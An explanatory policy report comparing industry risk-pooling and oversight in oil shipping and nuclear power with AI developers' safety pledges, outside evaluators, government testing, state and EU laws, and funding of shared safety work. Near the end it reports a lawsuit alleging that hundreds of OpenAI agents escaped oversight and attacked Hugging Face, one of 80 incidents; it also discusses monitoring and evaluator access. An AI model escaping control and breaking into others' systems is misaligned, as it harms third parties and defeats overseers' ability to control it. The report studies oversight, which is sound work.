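The main penalty falls on the government. If a country is two years behind with its reports, or one of its companies is two years behind with payments, the fund delays paying claims from that government and its public authorities after a spill, though it still assesses them. In February 2026 this applied to 15 states, according to IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). A government that doesn't expect a spill has little to lose from this penalty. Fishermen and hotel owners can still get their money. Cutting them off would put more pressure on their governments,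 but it would punish people who have no control over the reports or payments.

### Money without much prevention

The oil funds are good at paying victims, but they give oil companies little reason to prevent spills. A company pays the same amount per tonne of oil it receives, whether it hires the safest tanker available or the worst. A company that receives 1% of the oil pays about 1% of the fund's costs for any spill, including one from a ship it hired itself.

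Tankers have still become much safer. Large spills fell by more than 90% between the 1970s and the 2010s, according to ITOPF's records. Double hulls, government inspections in port and oil companies' own checks on ships are more likely causes than a charge of 2p or 3p a tonne. The shipowner's insurer has more reason to care about safety because it pays first, and it can charge more for a badly run ship or refuse to cover it.

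This is why uninsured tankers worry the Funds. The "dark fleet" consists of ships, often old and with unclear ownership, that carry oil outside the normal insurance system, mostly to get around sanctions. If one of them spills oil in a member state and nobody can find an owner or insurer able to pay, the Funds have to cover the owner's share too. Importers have already paid a £10 million levy for a 2024 spill from the Gulfstream off Trinidad and Tobago. That spill helped persuade the governments to act, and the Funds have since published guidance on investigating ships whose registration or insurance is unclear.

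### Nuclear power: paying for another company's accident

American nuclear operators share a pool into which they pay large sums only after a serious accident. The pool is part of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers injury and property damage to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for 2025.

Each reactor site has $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more than that $500 million, every reactor in the pool is charged an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million. The pool has 95 reactors, including one that has closed. A court can add up to 5% if the money may not be enough, which would bring the total to just over $16 billion.

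Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public:

Share per reactor = ($5 billion − $500 million) / 95 = $47.4 million

A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The most it could owe is $1.58 billion, before any surcharge. Owners can pay in yearly instalments, which makes it less likely that one accident will bankrupt several of them.

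No accident has yet triggered these payments, so the pool has no collection rate to compare with the oil fund's. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available in the first layer and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They had money ready for families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave. This is good evidence for arranging the money in advance, but not evidence of whether dozens of companies would promptly pay $158 million per reactor.

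### INPO's private grades

Nine months after the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, and the team usually includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. It watches people work, reviews the plant's problems and gives it a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

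INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. A chief executive with a weak plant has to face the people who might pay if it has an accident.

In 2010, INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the US commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that INPO had a budget of about $100 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member had. With 104 reactors in operation at the time, the budget came to nearly $1 million per reactor.

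Insurance makes it hard for a power company to leave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires an operator to have at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up its own site after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, sells this cover. NEIL requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Although INPO membership is nominally voluntary, a company that resigned would therefore risk losing its insurance and its permission to run a reactor.

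A plant manager is more likely to admit a mistake privately to an engineer from another plant than in a public report, and other plants can then learn from it. But secrecy also prevents local residents from seeing their plant's INPO rating. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The public therefore has to trust that the regulator will step in if INPO's private pressure fails.

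### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors ran much more reliably after 1979. Ellis told the commission that a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that by 2010 most went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Reactors also produced about 90% of their maximum possible output, up from about 60% three decades earlier. These figures are useful but indirect evidence of safety, because a reactor can run without interruption while a serious fault develops.

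INPO can't take credit for all of this improvement. In the same years, the federal regulator stationed inspectors at plants and ordered changes to training, equipment and emergency plans. Operators gained experience, and some weak plants closed. Power companies also lose money whenever a reactor stops, particularly if they sell electricity in a competitive market. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

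The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the company didn't make big changes until NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

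In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in water under high pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage. A second body provides less protection than it seems to if both rely on what the same managers tell them.

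In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) consider industry bodies key to the improved safety records of nuclear power and aviation. They value these bodies for drawing on companies' expertise and resources, as INPO does when it borrows staff from one plant to review another. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, and what happened at Peach Bottom is a good reason to include regulators.

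### Why sharing the loss isn't enough

A pool gives every company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but the reason can be too weak for any one of them to act on. Suppose a badly run reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs the public $5 billion, and that a yearly review would halve the chance:

Saving to the pool = 0.0005 × $4.5 billion = $2.25 million a year

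A $1 million review is clearly worthwhile for the industry as a whole. But it saves only about $24,000 per reactor, so a company with ten reactors would save $237,000 and wouldn't pay for the review on its own. Compulsory dues to a joint body solve this problem by splitting the cost among companies.

The pool's bills don't fully explain why companies pay INPO nearly $1 million per reactor either. They probably worry more that someone else's accident will shut down their own reactors, as happened to Japan's operators for a time. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million a year. If INPO's work reduced the yearly chance of a year-long national shutdown by a third of a percentage point, it would protect about $1 million of that revenue on average.

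Insurance can also make firms less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to control risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect firms, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the test is sensible. The oil funds charge every receiver the same rate and don't inspect tankers, leaving prevention to shipowners' insurers and governments. By contrast, NEIL can use INPO's grades to charge a poor performer more, and NRC can stop it from operating.

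A designer who copies only the pooling of accident costs should therefore expect it to compensate victims but not to improve safety much. Improving safety requires someone who can see a firm's poor results and make it pay for them before an accident.

### Does a cap on liability subsidise risk?

Critics of Price-Anderson object that it caps what nuclear companies can owe. Above about $16 billion, Congress has to decide whether to provide more, so taxpayers or victims bear the remaining risk. An accident could cost far more. In 2023 the Japanese government put compensation for Fukushima at about 9 trillion yen, or roughly $60 billion. A company that doesn't pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to prevent them and can sell its electricity for less than its full cost.

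Estimates of the subsidy differ widely. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 a year per reactor, while a 1990 academic study put it above $20 million. Much of the disagreement is about the chance of a disaster. If an accident would cost $45 billion more than the pool holds, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 makes the subsidy $450,000 per reactor, and a chance of 1 in 2,000 makes it $22.5 million. There have been too few major accidents to know which chance is closer to the truth.

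Defenders reply that unlimited liability is often worth less than it sounds. A company with $3 billion in assets can't pay a $15 billion claim, and its victims would share what was left after a bankruptcy. Under the pool, the other operators would pay most of that claim. The cap also doesn't protect a company from losing its own reactor, which may be worth billions. Supporters in 1957 also argued that private companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit, but this is much less persuasive for an industry that has had reactors for more than 60 years.

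The reply defends the pool more strongly than the cap, especially for a large company that could afford to pay more. A pool can also work without a cap. Germany put no limit on what the operator of a failed reactor could owe, and it also required €2.5 billion of guaranteed cover, most of which the power companies promised to provide for one another. A separate weakness of the American pool is that owners owe the same amount for every large reactor. As Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, an owner with an excellent record therefore pays as much per reactor for someone else's accident as one with a terrible record. Charging owners more for the worst-graded reactors would give them a reason to improve, though they would then fight much harder over their grades.

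## Checking what AI developers promised against what they did

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry institute whose teams visit and grade every member. Anyone checking whether AI developers keep their commitments has to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish. That began to change in the autumn of 2026, when two developers gave outside investigators desks in their offices.

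### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The administration created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

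In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight promises to break them into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, they split the promise on risks to society into four questions about whether a company supported its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company got a point for each question on which its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. They scored 16 companies, making 480 decisions in total.

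The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had a fair excuse, since it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and each scored at least 60%. The other ten companies therefore averaged at most about 47%.

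Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged only a little over half of the available points.

These figures measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept promises without getting credit. They also point out that some signatories hardly develop their own models, so a promise to guard weights does not suit them well.

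The scores can also overstate what a company has done because of its promises. A published policy on insider threats shows only that the policy exists, just as an audit certificate showed only that a chemical plant had procedures. A company that was already doing AI safety research gets a point for it even if the promise changed nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Without such reports, nobody can tell how much of the 53% resulted from the pledge.

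The wording also let some companies promise very little. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, had promised nothing about it. In September the administration extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### Seoul: a document by a deadline

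Governments got a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories came from more countries than the White House group and included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Mistral from France. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level.

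In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. Mistral, Samsung, IBM and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and said it would revise it within three months. The final version came out that August, more than three months late.

As with the carmakers' braking pledge, a deadline made failures easy to see, but it did much less to improve the quality of the frameworks. In late 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. The criteria were demanding, and a framework can score badly because it lacks detail even if the company's engineers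 are careful. But few of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard for anyone to tell whether they have exceeded it.

A company can also publish a safety framework and still leave the public uninformed about a particular model's safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google said it was meeting them. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for a model's safety report, so Google's report could be late by its critics' standards without clearly violating them.

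### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic had made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and everyone might be less safe.

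The argument has some merit, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole cost and may achieve little, like the firm in the earlier example that spends 10 to get back 3. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The costs of pausing had grown by 2026 because the company had far more revenue to lose and its models were much closer to the dangerous abilities the pledge covered. A promise to pause only if certain competitors did the same would have been weaker from the start but easier to believe.

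Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why, so the change should not count as a breach. But a study that scores companies only on their current promises would not record it, and Anthropic's score could even rise because a difficult promise is no longer on the list. Evaluators need to keep old versions of each company's policy and count withdrawn promises separately. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for companies with close rivals.

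### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic began within about five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that it gave six people from METR company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams. OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

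The terms differ a good deal. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
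| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it but can require redactions in set categories | Public reports, and a right to explain the limits on its work |

The excluded subjects at Anthropic are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material. This is a useful safeguard because a reader who learns that METR objected to a redaction has reason to be suspicious of it.

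METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Because the term "independent evaluator" can cover groups that need the company's approval to publish, a company's list of evaluators is of little use without the terms each one works under.

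At OpenAI, METR has the narrower tasks of examining alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro reports that Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training and that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to inspection, although it will publish its findings. If METR publishes on both companies, readers can compare what the same evaluator finds under looser and tighter terms.

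Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said evaluators learn a lot from these conversations because staff point out what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can get a formal statement from the company about things they have learned informally.

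Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as valuable work by credible groups that nobody had forced OpenAI to let in, but concluded that it did not yet meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy because it asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, without specifying how much the evaluator should see. OpenAI has made good progress by that standard.

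Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions that an evaluator should meet, including owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consultancy Accenture, which has a business partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt its models. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a damning report than a non-profit would.

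Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish and rely on others to act, and it can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

### Testing by government institutes

Governments also get access to models through bilateral agreements with developers. The US institute that became CAISI said its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The British government's February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. An institute that finds something alarming can warn the company and other parts of government, but these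 agreements don't let it stop a release.

The early record was poor. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Politico reported the following April that Google DeepMind was the only major company to have allowed the British institute anything close to pre-release testing. The record improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes published the results and warned that they had had limited time for the tests.

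The best evidence that this testing changes anything comes from ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025 that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two security faults that, combined with another attack, could have let a hacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Finding and fixing a specific fault is far more convincing evidence than a count of meetings or agreements. But the account comes from OpenAI, and companies have less reason to describe tests that led to disagreements.

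To calculate a compliance rate, we would need to know which models each institute asked for, when it received them and how long it had before release. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may be reluctant to publish this information, since a company that looks bad could stop sending models. A newspaper, not the institute, made the 2024 complaints public.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The summary describes the White House Accord, announced three months later, as a move in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

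### The White House Accord

Trump signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 promises, are not among the six.

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
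- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible on paper. It includes a board committee, which the 2023 promises lacked, so directors at least can't claim later that nobody told them. But there is no penalty for ignoring it, and according to Kumari, the companies themselves will meet to set standards and best practices. Competitors who write their own standard, as the furniture makers did, share an interest in one that all of them can already meet.

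On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027.

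The FTC chairman's role could matter more than anything in the Accord's text, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public. If a company told its customers that it followed the Accord and then ignored it, the FTC could treat that as deception, even though the Accord isn't law. But the FTC doesn't have to bring such a case, and an administration that favours self-policing may not want one.

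At their meeting on 3 December, the companies and the task force set deadlines for internal teams and controls as well as for auditors and board committees. By 31 December, each company should also have formed its internal team and announced a process for introducing its internal controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls. An auditor that starts work in December may therefore have no agreed minimum standards to audit against for its first month.

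Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced outside evaluators by the time of the meeting, so they have little more to do to meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor. The deadline will be a better test of the other four developers. But hiring an auditor is easy even for them, and whether the public sees anything the auditor writes will be more informative.

### Europe: a law with a voluntary code attached

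Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. All must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that the leading models exceed. Suppliers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

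The Act's wording is general, so the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code, but unlike a company that turns down an ordinary pledge, it still has the same legal duties under the Act and must show by some other means that it is meeting them. This probably helps explain why so many others signed, since a company that follows the code can expect fewer questions from the regulator. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, agreed to write one under the code.

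The code is also more precise than the White House Accord about outside evaluators. Under the code, companies should use them for models with systemic risk unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could apply often while so few groups have the necessary skills.

For the first year the duties were law, but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, so the four months to early December left little time to finish a case. Comparing how companies behaved before and after August 2026 would show how much the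 fines change behaviour beyond the legal duties alone, but much of the evidence will be in documents that companies send to the Commission in confidence.

### California: holding a company to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

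A company can also be penalised for failing to follow its own framework. This makes something very like the Seoul promise enforceable without legislators having to decide what good safety practice is. The weakness is that the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law of this kind therefore gives companies a reason to promise less.

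In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one it misses, but it also means that the most demanding promises tend to end up in the document nobody can enforce.

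The first public complaints under the law concerned OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group also alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but had not done so for its latest models. No court has ruled on the group's claims, but they show that outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework, and that the company can cite loose wording in its defence.

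When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on much older law. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's rules on unfair competition and nuisance. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In a statement in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

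Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he complains of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

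The case matters for voluntary pledges because Bonta treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as deceptive. Workers could not enforce Walmart's supplier code because they were not a party to it, but an attorney general doesn't need to be a party to a promise if he can show that it misled the public. A voluntary statement may therefore carry more legal risk than the company intended. California's unfair-competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The maximum is $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counts once, but $250 million if the court finds that OpenAI misled 100,000 customers and counts each of them.

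If Bonta wins, some companies will take more care to keep their promises. Others will promise less, or write "we aim to" instead of "we will", as the Accord's signatories did in their commitment on board meetings.

### How far pledges and laws can be compared

The 53% in the White House study is an average over 30 questions for each company, while the 60% for Seoul is the share of companies that produced one document, so the two figures aren't comparable. Nobody has yet published a similar study of what companies did under the AI Act or SB 53.

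Such a study will be hard to do well. The same few companies made the pledges and are subject to the laws, so there is no obvious comparison group. When OpenAI publishes a safety framework, it helps to satisfy the Seoul commitments, the European code and SB 53 at once, and no outsider can tell which was the reason. Timing doesn't reveal the reason either. OpenAI announced its outside assessors on the day California sued, but it must have begun negotiating with the four organisations well before then.

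The laws also demand little that the leading companies had not already promised. Most large American developers had published a framework before SB 53 required one, so the law has probably added few new documents. It does more to make frameworks harder to withdraw. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without legal consequences, but a company covered by SB 53 can't legally go without a framework. We will learn how much this matters only when a company wants to drop an expensive commitment that the law requires it to keep.

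Secrecy makes the comparison harder. Researchers could score the 2023 pledges because the evidence was public, but reports of safety incidents in California go to the state in confidence. A law could therefore work better than a pledge while giving outsiders less to measure. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries of incidents every year. If these include the number of reports and how many arrived within 15 days, researchers will be able to make a first estimate of compliance with a binding AI safety duty, although the estimate will not cover incidents that companies failed to report.

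## Finding who pays for shared AI safety work

Neither the 2023 promises nor the White House Accord called for AI developers to pay into a common fund. Developers spend heavily on safety, but mostly on their own models, so their spending is weak evidence about whether they will pay for work that helps their rivals.

Four kinds of shared work matter most in AI:

- Independent evaluation, if the evaluator publishes its findings or gives them to a government.
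- Safety research that anyone can read and build on.
- Incident reporting that lets other companies learn from an accident.
- Common security work, such as warning rivals about a new way to attack a model.

A company that hires testers and keeps their report to itself has bought a private service.

### What companies and governments have put in

The nearest thing to a common fund is the AI Safety Fund, created in late 2023. Its company backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page also lists philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund had "over $10 million", a figure the Forum still quoted in December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If the four companies gave half of $10 million, they paid an average of $1.25 million each.

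The fund has made two rounds of grants and has some money left. Its first round funded only research on models already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers therefore couldn't use that money to study a model before its release, when the developer can still fix a fault before it harms anyone outside the company.

The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund since, so the developers' own industry body now handles the money for research on their models. It may do this fairly, but GambleAware's experience suggests that some people will trust the results less.

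The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research. In February 2026 the government announced that £27 million would be available, including £5.6 million (about 21%) from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others, according to a press release that Granted AI reposted.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants. About 7.5% succeeded. A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to be the problem, though some of those rejected presumably weren't worth funding.

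Griffin describes the £27 million as money the institute was distributing, but the government had said only that it would be "made available". Spending all of it on the first 60 teams would have given them an average of £450,000 each and left nothing for the second round planned for that summer, so either the first grants averaged less than that or the second round needed new money.

Public budgets are larger than these company contributions. The British institute reports funding of about £66 million a year. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute that later became CAISI. CAISI is part of NIST, a much larger standards agency, and can draw on NIST's staff, so the government may spend more than that on testing AI.

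| Fund or body | Date | Who pays | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Since late 2023 | Four developers and philanthropic donors | Over $10 million in total | Cash; two rounds of grants made |
| OpenAI's "superalignment" grants | December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Cash, as announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | The foundation, which owns part of OpenAI | $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" | Promised, with no deadline |
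| New York's AI evaluation centre | January 2026 | Donations and capital funding | $55 million | Announced |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | UK government, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | £27 million | Announced; first 60 grants awarded |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | Promised |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yearly | UK taxpayers | About £66 million | Government budget |
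| CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) | 2024 | US taxpayers | Up to $10 million | Government budget |

This table's total would be meaningless because the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would make up almost all of it. The foundation didn't say how much of that would go to AI resilience, which is a broader category than safety research. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends partly on the company's success.

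Credits are also worth less than cash. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find and fix faults in widely used software. This shared security work is useful, but the recipients can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models, not on salaries. If $100 of credits costs Anthropic $40 in computing, the full $100 million in credits would cost it $40 million.

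The company-backed rows add up to a little over $30 million in cash since late 2023, part of it from philanthropists. For the Alignment Project, this total includes only OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution. Developers make other grants too, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be several times higher to match one year of the British institute's budget.

Some contributions to shared safety work never appear as grants. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about threats and vulnerabilities, as the forum described in a February 2026 update, and the main cost of this is presumably staff time. METR, which does some of the best-known independent testing, has long relied on donations, mostly from philanthropists. It has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models.

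### New York's bill for its own oversight

New York is about to make developers pay under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that its duties were too vague. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

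New York's Department of Financial Services has a new office, DIGIT, to oversee developers. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to cover DIGIT's costs of administering the Act "in pro rata shares". A large developer can't legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

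New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The Act sets no amount and no cap, and "pro rata" could mean several things. Suppose DIGIT employs 50 people at a cost of $200,000 each, and three developers with very different revenues have to pay the $10 million total.

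| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $3.33 million | $5.15 million |
| $65 billion | $3.33 million | $4.78 million |
| $1 billion | $3.33 million | $0.07 million |

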